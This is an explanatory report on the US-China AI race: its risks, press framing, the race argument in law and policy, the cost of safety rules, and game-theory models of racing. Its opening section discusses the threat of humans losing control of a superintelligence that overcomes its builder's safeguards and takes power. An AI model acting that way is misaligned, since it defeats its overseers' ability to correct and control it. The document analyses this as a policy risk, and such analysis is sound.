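Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see three dangers in a race to superintelligence. The country that starts the race could lose it. The race could also lead to war, because each side may misjudge the balance of power or fear that it is about to shift, and faster military systems leave less time to think in a crisis. Defeat and war were also risks in earlier arms races. The third danger is that people could lose control of the AI, which, unlike an atomic bomb, could take power for itself. This could happen because a powerful system is quicker and easier to build than one that is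 also safe.

Competition makes loss of control more likely even if most developers are careful, because the least cautious one determines the outcome. Suppose five laboratories each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 percent. Rendall and colleagues also quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in such a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

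The advantage AI could give the United States and the danger of losing control of it tend to grow together. AI that people can easily control is probably too weak to defeat a nuclear power. If it can overcome every Chinese defence, it may also be able to overcome the safeguards of the company that built it. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to sweep aside factories, alliances and armies. It might, if research on controlling AI keeps up with research on making it more capable, but the country would then need to succeed at both.

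### Does a careful developer need a lead?

Some people who fear losing control of AI see that danger as a reason to race. Aschenbrenner argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous point and do extra safety work without being overtaken. He argued that it could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies feel pressure to skip safety testing and governments hesitate to regulate. It also worries about China leading instead, noting that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025.

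The numbers in Anthropic's case are consistent. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two for safety work, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of four or seven months is too short for that, but the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes to secure might be enough. A leader that paused might have somewhat longer than its lead before its rival caught up, as in Gan's model.

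Whether a lead gives the world more time for safety work depends on how the leader gets it. Suppose the leader is 36 months from superintelligence and its rival is 40. The leader can spend four months on safety and still arrive no later than the rival. If the leader speeds up so that it could arrive in 24 months, it has 16 months to spend on safety, but the rival still arrives in month 40, so the world has no more time than before. The leader can, however, spend those 16 months studying very advanced models, which Amodei considers a large benefit. He compares safety research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

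But the rival is unlikely to stay on its old schedule. If it copies some of the leader's advances, or becomes alarmed and spends more, it might arrive in month 32. The leader then has eight months for safety work instead of four, but superintelligence arrives eight months earlier. Slowing the rival works better in this example. If chip controls delay it until month 52, the leader has 16 months for safety work without speeding up. This is a strength of Anthropic's proposal, but Beijing may see the controls as an attempt to shut it out permanently. Rendall and colleagues argue that a China that isn't yet racing to superintelligence may then feel compelled to start.

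A country with a lead might also not use it to improve safety. Aschenbrenner assumed that Washington would consider safety an important goal, but Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right aims. A national lead also doesn't belong to any one company, so if Anthropic paused for a year because China was a year behind, OpenAI or Google could pass it within weeks.

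Amodei's plan includes coordination among companies in democratic countries. He admits that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. *America First* suggests that American laboratories might be able to slow down together and still keep their lead, if Chinese models depend heavily enough on American ones. It calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much each foreign release depends on what is already public from American models.

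Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to refrain from attacking while the United States builds a superintelligence, and then either to accept American terms or to be disarmed with acceptable losses. Even if the plan worked, the monopoly could help someone seize power inside the United States. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also worries about this, because a fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that professional soldiers would refuse.

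Rendall and colleagues prefer that governments share what they learn about keeping control of a superintelligence, regardless of who is ahead. Each government has a reason to do so, because none wants its rival to lose control of one. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but expects them to go best when the United States has a large lead. Sharing may be harder with AI than it was with locks, because some methods that make a model easier to control also make it more useful to customers and armies, and a laboratory that shares those methods gives up part of its lead.

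## How does the race framing shape press coverage?

Most people follow the competition between American and Chinese AI through the news, and many of the most prominent stories are about who is ahead. When a Chinese lab releases a strong model, reporters who think of AI as a race ask whether the United States has lost its lead. That leaves less room for other questions, such as what the model is useful for and whether it is safe. But explicit race language is rarer in AI news than the best-known headlines suggest, and its effect on readers is uncertain.

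### What a frame does

Many communication scholars use Robert Entman's 1993 definition of framing. To frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it and what to do about it.

A frame can shape a story without making it inaccurate. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that is nearly as good as the best American one and much cheaper. A reporter thinking of a race writes that the American lead is shrinking. In that story, the problem is that the United States is falling behind, the cause might be leaky export controls, and the remedy is to tighten them or to build faster. A business reporter could write about the companies that can now afford such a model, and a security reporter could ask whether anyone has tested how well it hacks. All three stories might be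 accurate, but only the first treats the release as a loss for the United States.

Critics of political journalism have complained for decades about "horse-race" coverage, which follows the polls and the candidates' tactics more closely than their policies. Thomas Patterson of Harvard found that 42 percent of the coverage of the 2016 US general election was about the horse race and 10 percent about policy. *Jockeying for attention*, a 2024 Reynolds Journalism Institute guide for reporters by Andy Lee Roth and Shealeigh Voitl, applies the criticism to AI. It notes that horse-race reporters often exaggerate the leader's strengths and the weaknesses of whoever is behind, and it recommends a rule from the journalism professor Jay Rosen, "Not the odds, but the stakes."

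Reporting on who is ahead makes more sense in an election than in the AI rivalry between the US and China. An election has a date, officials count the votes, and the winner takes office. The AI rivalry has no equivalent way to settle who won, so reporters have to choose a measure before they can say which country is ahead, and that choice can decide the answer.

### One chip, four readings

Liu and Widder compared how four groups discussed DeepSeek in the months after it released R1: the US government, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Reddit users, and users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They traced the themes of sovereignty, scale and openness through each group's texts, tied each theme to a physical object such as a chip or a data centre, and summarised the dominant view in each group.

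Coverage of the Nvidia H800, the chip DeepSeek used for training, is the clearest example. Nvidia had reduced the chip's specifications so that it could sell it in China under US export controls. US officials saw the chip as a leak in those controls. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips "while skirting US export controls" and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhua described the same controls as a failed blockade, writing that the United States was trying to strangle Chinese industry and that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that it could.

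The online discussions had less to do with national pride. Reddit users connected the chip mostly with Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software. That dependence fit poorly with Xinhua's story of a broken blockade, and the engineers' point was a better guide than either official account to how independent Chinese AI had become.

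The official accounts are weak because almost any result would have fitted them. American officials took DeepSeek's success as a reason for tighter controls, but if DeepSeek had failed, they could have said the controls were working and should stay. Xinhua could have blamed a failure on American strangulation.

Liu and Widder argue that politicians and companies use talk of a race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions. People then cite the resulting data centres and export controls as proof of a race, and so as a reason for more. DeepSeek's R1 model might have interrupted this cycle, because it had apparently needed only a small fraction of the compute that people assumed its American rivals used. Instead, American officials concluded that they had to build energy supplies and data centres even faster.

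This describes well how such claims can reinforce themselves, but Liu and Widder go too far in denying that commentators are describing a real race. American and Chinese laboratories do compete, and outsiders can measure the lag between their models. More compute has also produced better models, as OpenAI found with o1, so a new data centre does more than reflect its builders' beliefs. Texts can show that people used talk of a race to justify spending, but not that they would have spent less without that justification. The comparison is also uneven, since it sets American government documents against a Chinese news agency, and Reddit and Zhihu users are not typical of either public.

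### From Sputnik to Nvidia's share price

On January 26, 2025, six days after DeepSeek released R1, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the model AI's "Sputnik moment". The next day Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. More than a year later, Thorbecke (2026) still used the $600 billion figure to introduce DeepSeek in *Silicon Valley's Uproar Elevates DeepSeek*.

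Nothing about the model had changed that week. Investors sold because they feared efficient models would reduce demand for chips, and an equally efficient American model would have given them the same reason to sell. The race framing, however, made the loss look like a result of China overtaking the United States. Investors soon changed their minds about Nvidia, which that October became the first company worth $5 trillion.

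Other writers chose even more dramatic comparisons. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* likens R1 to the Trinity test, the first atomic bomb explosion. *DeepSeek*, an essay that The Conversation published in February 2025, describes a "geopolitical earthquake" and quotes former secretary of state Mike Pompeo calling the model a "shot across America's bow". The Trinity comparison is the most misleading of these, because the United States was ahead when it carried out that test, whereas DeepSeek was catching up with OpenAI. The Soviet test of 1949 would be a closer parallel. Xinhua's writers made a similar mistake from the Chinese side when they wrote that R1 had come out of nowhere and put China in the lead.

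Some coverage was more careful. On the day of the crash, an article in Fortune (2025) said R1 did not mean that China had won the race or even taken the lead, because American companies would build on the new results, which they did. But the writer still had to spend space answering who had won.

The Columbia Journalism Review noted that much of the coverage had treated DeepSeek as a geopolitical story. It interviewed Viola Zhou, who reports on Chinese technology for the news site Rest of World. She had read posts on X by DeepSeek's researchers and found them proud of a scientific result, eager to share it and busy discussing technical questions with researchers at American companies. She said the headlines were all about China competing with America or getting around its chip ban. She thought business, reputation and pride explained more of what people in the industry did than politics did,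 though she didn't claim that politics was irrelevant.

Zhou also described how the race framing affects what reporters can find out. Chinese entrepreneurs avoid English-language media because they expect anything they say to become "part of a US-China story". Foreign reporters have trouble getting visas, and Chinese citizens usually can't work inside the country as correspondents for foreign outlets. Many reporters therefore write about Chinese companies from abroad, with few people to quote. American politicians and investors are much easier to reach, so even reporters who don't want to write about a race may end up with mostly material about one.

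DeepSeek stayed in the news all year. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by the media-monitoring company Carma, examined 12,000 articles from 2025 and found DeepSeek in 19 percent of AI coverage worldwide, compared with 36 percent for ChatGPT and 11 percent for Google's Gemini. These figures measure attention rather than framing, but DeepSeek probably wouldn't have received more attention than Gemini if it had been an American start-up.

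### Kimi K3, eighteen months later

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the press again asked who was ahead, but the answers were more complicated. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described separate contests over the most capable models and over open-weight ones. Its reporters saw Kimi K3 as a sign of how quickly an American lead could shrink and warned that China might "run away with" open-weight AI. They also described American companies' releases in response. Their final question was commercial and would be just as pressing if Moonshot were an American company: they asked what would happen to the leading laboratories' business if customers could get most of what they needed from cheaper models.

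The New York Times' *Why Silicon Valley Can’t Stop Looking Over Its Shoulder at China* (2026) reported that Chinese AI was nearly as good as the leading American technology, but that it was "still America’s race to lose". This is probably a fair summary of who is ahead, but it doesn't indicate what the United States would lose, or when. Ten days later, Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026) instead described the race as a battle over access, between open and closed models.

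Scientific American covered Kimi K3 without asking which country was winning. It explained that an open-weight model may not be open-source, because the developer may publish the weights without the training data or enough information for others to study how it made the model. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that organisations might not know what was in such a model or whether it would send their data elsewhere. A hospital deciding whether to use Kimi K3 would learn more from this coverage than from a ranking of countries.

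After R1's release in 2025, many reporters described a single contest in which China had suddenly drawn level. By 2026 they had learned to distinguish open models from closed ones and price from capability. But they still framed the story as a race, or as two races, and some of the most useful facts about Kimi K3, such as its weakness at hacking, did not fit that framing well.

### How common is race language?

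People remember dramatic headlines, so headlines are a poor guide to how often journalists write about an AI race. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, has made the most thorough attempts to count. In 2020 its paper *Mainframes* examined more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019. It looked for any description of AI development as a contest between governments or companies, including phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". The number of such articles grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most writers used this language to explain the state of the world. Others used it to call for action or to criticise the idea of a race, and both uses were more common in Defense One, which also publishes opinion, than in Reuters.

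*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) extended the search to more than seven million articles from 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI. The table shows how often each of four frames appeared.

| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a competition | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| AI as a threat to jobs | 688 | 0.5% |
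| AI as an economic gold rush | 670 | 0.6% |
| "Killer robots" | 480 | 0.2% |

Competition was by far the most common of the four, but more than 95 percent of AI articles used none of them. Many were financial news. The true share of race stories was probably higher than 1.3 percent, because a computer counted most phrases only when they appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI. It would probably have missed "China is in a battle to lead the world in AI", where "battle" is 22 characters away. But the count also includes rivalry between companies, so it overstates how much of this language was about the United States and China.

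At least before 2021, companies' publicity departments, not just journalists, were among the heaviest users of competitive language about AI. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, accounted for 380 of the 1,702 occurrences of the competition frame. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it accounted for about 30 percent. The New York Times used the frame 105 times in nine years, slightly less often than it wrote about killer robots (121 times).

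These counts end before ChatGPT and before the broad American chip controls, so they are weak evidence of how common race language is now. Later studies have mostly measured other things. *Digital technology races between China and the US* (Xie and Jiang, 2025) analysed 2,106 reports about Chinese digital technology in The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal from 2016 to 2023 and found growing "techno-nationalism". The study covered more than AI, and a country's newspapers may sound more nationalistic simply because its government has become more nationalistic.

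Two studies found that Chinese outlets covered AI more favorably than American or North American ones. *A 'New Arms Race'?* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) compared The Washington Post with the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. The American paper was more critical of AI, and the Hong Kong paper presented it more as a source of economic growth and global influence. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found a similar difference in a much larger sample of 8,924 articles. It estimated that the odds of presenting AI as a cautionary tale were less than half as high for Chinese outlets as for North American ones, or about two thirds as high after accounting for how positive the articles were overall. The Chinese outlets included the South China Morning Post and China Daily, which publish in English and write partly for foreigners.

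American reporters can write about a race and still be wary of the technology. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American dailies, found that their tone was generally cautious but more positive in articles where only developers or sellers talked about their own AI tools. Race stories may also depend on whom reporters call, since companies that want to build faster or be regulated less are eager to talk about China.

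### Does the metaphor change minds?

The best-known experiment on metaphors in the news dates from 2011, when the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on rising crime in a fictional city. Some read that crime was a beast preying on the city and others that it was a virus infecting the city, but the statistics were the same. Readers of the beast version were more than 15 percentage points more likely to recommend policing and punishment, while readers of the virus version leaned more towards social reform. Most said they had relied on the statistics, and hardly anyone named the metaphor as an influence.

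This result has not held up consistently. In 2014, Gerard Steen and two colleagues ran four follow-up experiments that included a version of the report without a metaphor, and found no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied a year later that attitudes to crime had changed since their original study, and reported an effect again in new experiments. Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard combined earlier studies of persuasion in 2002 and found that metaphors were slightly more persuasive than literal language. The correlation was about 0.07, which accounts for roughly half of one percent of the variation in people's attitudes.

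An experiment on climate change comes closer to the AI race. In 2017 Stephen Flusberg, Teenie Matlock and Thibodeau had Americans read about either a "war" or a "race" against climate change. The war version made readers feel more urgency and see more risk. If this carries over to AI, "arms race" may affect readers more than "race" does, mostly because of the word "arms". But a race against climate change differs from a race against a foreign rival like China, and a single reading in an experiment can't show how years of similar headlines affect people.

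Polls suggest that the race framing has a limited influence on public opinion. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 percent preferred to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. Gallup's partner in the survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had no obvious reason to want this answer, since it is a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt that wants the United States to stay ahead of China. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 72 percent of voters wanted AI development to slow down and 8 percent wanted it to speed up, although the poll's sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, campaigns for regulation.

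Years of talk about winning had evidently not persuaded most Americans to put speed first. Many might still want their country to lead, since people can favour both safety rules and an advantage over China as long as they don't have to choose. The race metaphor could still matter if it persuades a few hundred people in Washington, even if it doesn't move most voters.

### Articles that reject the race

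Criticism of the race metaphor became common in mainstream outlets in 2025 and 2026. In July 2025, the week Trump declared that America would win, Axios called the race "more a convenient fiction that marshals money and minds" than a conflict whose outcome matters. Colin Kahl's January 2026 article in Foreign Affairs called the idea of a single finish line and a single victor misleading. That month DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026) put "race" in quotation marks in its headline. In September, Chang Che's *There Is No A.I. "Race"* in The New Yorker argued that the first to innovate rarely wins.

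A milder version of the framing keeps the word "race" but gives the two countries different goals. Ruwitch and Inskeep (2026), in *As US focuses on perfecting AI models*, told American public-radio listeners that the countries were running "two different AI races". In a New York Times essay excerpted in *The Chinese conceptualize A.I. differently than Americans and are deploying it differently* (2026), Jacob Dreyer wrote that they were "racing in different directions". Countries moving in different directions aren't literally racing each other, but the phrase is still useful because it helps readers see that a Chinese success in factories and an American success with a frontier model are progress toward different goals. It fits the Chinese government better than it fits DeepSeek or Moonshot, whose founders say they want AGI too.

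Most of these critics were writing essays or analysis, so they had time to ask whether there was a race. A reporter with an hour to cover a new model usually lacks that time. Axios has published both kinds of article, calling the race a fiction in 2025 and reporting in 2026 that the race had split in two.

Some critics think the coverage is too hard on China, but The Daily Economy's *China’s AI Hype Echoes Mao’s ‘Satellite’ Era* complains that parts of the American media repeat a story of Chinese leadership that suits Beijing. The article's prediction that Chinese AI will only follow is unconvincing. Its concern about the coverage is fair, though, because reporters who want a dramatic story need a strong challenger, which gives them a reason to overrate the latest Chinese model.

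### Is "race" simply what governments say?

Journalists have a good defence for using the word "race", because they did not invent it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples of such language from both American parties. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said, "we want to win against China". President Biden had insisted in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. A reporter who left this language out would hide how the people in charge see the contest.

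The language has also moved from speeches into orders. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, found the phrase "In the AI arms race" in a January 2026 memorandum on military AI, in a passage about making the parts of computer systems easy to replace. The memo presents the arms race as a given, without arguing that one exists. Singh overstates the case in adding that nobody outside the laboratories can measure who is winning, so the numbers come from companies that profit from them. CAISI and others run their own tests, though outsiders do know little about unreleased models.

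Some people who build AI also speak of a race. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, on why he keeps working on systems that may soon replace him. If he stopped, he wrote, other companies would develop their models anyway, so he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". He was describing competition among companies, including Chinese ones, and what it would do to his career. A headline that presented his remark as evidence of a race between Washington and Beijing would change its meaning.

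The defence works best when reporters make clear who is speaking. "Trump says America will win the AI race" attributes the claim to Trump, but "Who is winning the AI race?" is the reporter's own question, and it assumes that someone can win. Editors blur this difference when they add the race to stories about something else. In *‘I have to do it’* (September 2025), a profile of Zhu Songchun, The Guardian wrote that he might "hold the key to who wins the global AI race". Zhu thinks today's leading models are the wrong approach to general intelligence, which is a more interesting reason to read about him.

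Repeating a government's slogan can also mislead readers about its policy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that Washington has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which suggests that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Reporters who take the slogan as a description of policy will have trouble explaining why it allowed these sales.

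## How does the race framing shape law and policy?

When Washington let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, supporters and opponents of the sales both said they wanted America to win the AI race. Opposing sides made similar arguments in disputes over safety testing, open-weight models and state laws. The race argument helped delay or soften some American policies but blocked few outright. It also did not stop the two governments from starting talks on AI in 2026.

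### Who uses the argument

Companies were warning about a race with China years before ChatGPT. The journalist Yi-Ling Liu traces this history in Transformer, drawing on a study she wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. At a 2018 Senate hearing that followed a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Two years earlier, he had been trying to win over the Chinese government.

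Defence contractors used the race argument to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, then at Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir, which sells AI software to armed forces, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The warnings may not have led to the contracts, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy such software.

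OpenAI has used the argument more widely than most. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. When the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules.

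On copyright, OpenAI argued that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked and American developers could not. Anthropic's experience is weak evidence against this. In 2025 it agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies of their books, and it still had the top-rated model in late 2026. But the judge in that case had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the settlement shows little about what a ban on such training would do.

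Liu and her colleagues are not neutral observers, because Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also paid for think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's chip controls. But Liu discloses this, and most of her examples are public statements that anyone can check.

Some industry witnesses in Congress instead cited China as an example of regulation to avoid. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI oversight hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia AI, who urged senators not to adopt regulations like China's. His argument implies that Chinese companies already face stricter rules, which fits poorly with the claim that regulation would give China the lead. China has had binding rules for public chatbots since August 2023, and its laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier. But many of those rules concern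 political content, so China's experience is weak evidence of how much safety testing would burden companies.

### One race, opposite policies

The Biden administration and Anthropic wanted export controls to keep advanced chips from China so that the United States would stay ahead. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". The R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* blames poorly communicated export controls for driving other countries towards local suppliers, and expects China to benefit.

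The two sides disagree partly because they have different goals. Selling chips to a Chinese laboratory makes little sense if the goal is AGI, but it does make sense if the goal is David Sacks's 80 percent share of the market.

Supporters of open-weight models make the same kind of argument. In July 2026, amid talk of a ban, Jensen Huang urged Washington in a public letter not to restrict these models, arguing that American leadership depended on an open ecosystem. More than 100 companies signed the letter, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026).

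The race argument had its most visible effect in May 2026, when the White House called off the signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity. Under the draft, developers could volunteer to let the government examine powerful models during a 90-day window before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the cancellation came about three hours before President Trump was due to sign. Trump said he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China.

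Sacks had called Trump that morning and reportedly warned that a voluntary system could turn into licensing and slow American companies down. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had also spoken to Trump in the hours before, though PYMNTS reported that Musk denied pressing him to shelve the order. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, Trump may have used China mainly to justify a decision he made for that reason.

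Trump issued a version of the order on June 2, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, with a testing window of up to 30 days. The lobbying had apparently led to a short delay and a shorter window. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't immediately check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the restriction on June 30.

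The administration had put off voluntary testing to protect the US lead, but it then forced two of the country's best models off the market for more than two weeks. The Internet Governance Project thinks the race framing encourages this kind of control, because a government that sees AI as a weapon against a rival has a reason to review models and keep foreigners away from them. The companies that asked Washington for help against China had probably hoped for less regulation.

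### Did it stop the states?

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Legislators passed it anyway, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. His main stated objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost rather than by how risky their use was, so the veto is weak evidence that the China argument worked.

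In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". But the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Senators had other concerns, including the protection of children and artists, and the states' right to make their own laws.

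Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act that December, days after Trump had issued an order threatening action against states whose AI laws he opposed. From January 2027, New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost them $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

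The race argument therefore didn't stop these laws, although it may have weakened them. SB 53 requires less of developers than SB 1047 would have, and New York's legislature originally voted for higher fines, of up to $10 million for a first violation. Companies also complained about cost and legal uncertainty, so it's impossible to tell how much the race argument contributed to these changes. Since then the states have moved towards stricter rules. In polls, most Americans said they would accept slower development in return for safety rules, which probably made the race argument less effective with state politicians.

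Some companies also changed their approach. By May 2026, OpenAI supported Trump's order on testing and was seeking regulation in the states with the White House's approval, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*.

### What would safety rules cost?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief that a country must drop safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* he doesn't dispute the race, but he rejects three assumptions behind this belief: that dropping the rules would produce a lasting lead, that the rules slow developers down considerably, and that a country would gain more security from the extra speed than it lost by giving up the rules. He is most convincing on the lasting lead, because competitors have usually caught up within months. His claim that regulation often helps innovation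 is weaker. He credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD, but both also had substantial government support.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of AI safety, starting with tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking critical infrastructure. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run such tests, had annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to run them, compared with at least $25 billion to train a model such as GPT-6, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to the cost.

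People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would raise this figure to about 1 percent. He added perhaps another 1 percent for future demands, such as outside audits. If the United States can train a model with ten times as much compute as China, a 2 percent increase in cost would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times (10 divided by 1.02).

Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to that lead, a 2 percent loss of compute shortens it by three to six days.

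Chip policy has a much larger effect. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Large legal sales could cut the ratio to about two. He criticises Sacks and others for citing the race to oppose safety rules while supporting chip sales to China.

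In practice, the large American advantage in compute has brought a lead of months, not the one to two years he assumes, so the United States has less room for mistakes than his estimate implies. But if ten times the compute is worth only seven months, losing 2 percent of compute would set the United States back by less than two days.

Delay is a more serious problem than money. A company that held a model back for the 90 days in Trump's draft order would lose most of a four-month lead with its customers. It would lose less of its research lead, because its own staff could meanwhile use the model and start training the next one. Small costs could also add up. Ten rules that each raised costs by 10 percent would multiply them by 2.6 and cut a tenfold advantage to 3.9, although the state laws have so far cost much less than that.

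Alexander concedes that rules for the users of AI could do more damage than rules for its developers. Colorado's 2024 law, as passed, would make schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for important decisions check it for discrimination every year. A small clinic might avoid AI altogether as a result, which matters because he thinks China's best chance of pulling ahead is in applications. His 2 percent figure also excludes proposals that would deliberately slow development, such as the speed limits Amodei wants. Alexander sympathises with the AI safety movement, but he shows his calculations, so a sceptic can substitute other figures and see how the result changes.

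### How talk of a race could start one

Even if safety rules are a small burden, each government may fear that the other will exploit any restraint, which is a security dilemma. Washington restricts China's access to chips and describes this as a defence against military uses. Beijing sees an attempt to hold back its economy, so it builds up its own chip industry and looks for ways to put pressure on the United States. American officials can then cite that response as proof that China was racing all along. Foreign Affairs calls this a "snowball effect" and warns that China could seek leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait.

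On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but not to offer access through websites or apps. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk. The draft came three weeks after Trump and Xi met in Washington, and like American policy, it treats AI as something to keep from a rival. But the ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. It also said that one aim was to prevent misuse, so China might want such controls even without a race.

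Race talk can also make it harder to argue for restraint. Samm Sacks of New America was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. At one meeting there, a Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it fits the warning in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China might feel compelled to start racing if the race narrative takes hold.

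The United States has raced against an imaginary lead before. In the late 1950s many politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961 American intelligence knew that the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States had. Washington still built a thousand Minuteman missiles over the next few years, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up. The Soviet leaders had other reasons for their build-up, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis, but the American build-up had also left them behind.

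### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how a race could affect safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

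In the model, a team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 1.4 and 1.1, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 1.4 minus 0.8, or 0.6. The follower can beat that with a safety level just under 0.5, which gives it a nearly 50 percent chance of a safe victory, worth about 0.5. Losing would give it an 80 percent chance of a result it values at 0.5, worth only 0.4. The follower therefore has a reason to cut safety, and the leader has to cut its own to stay in front.

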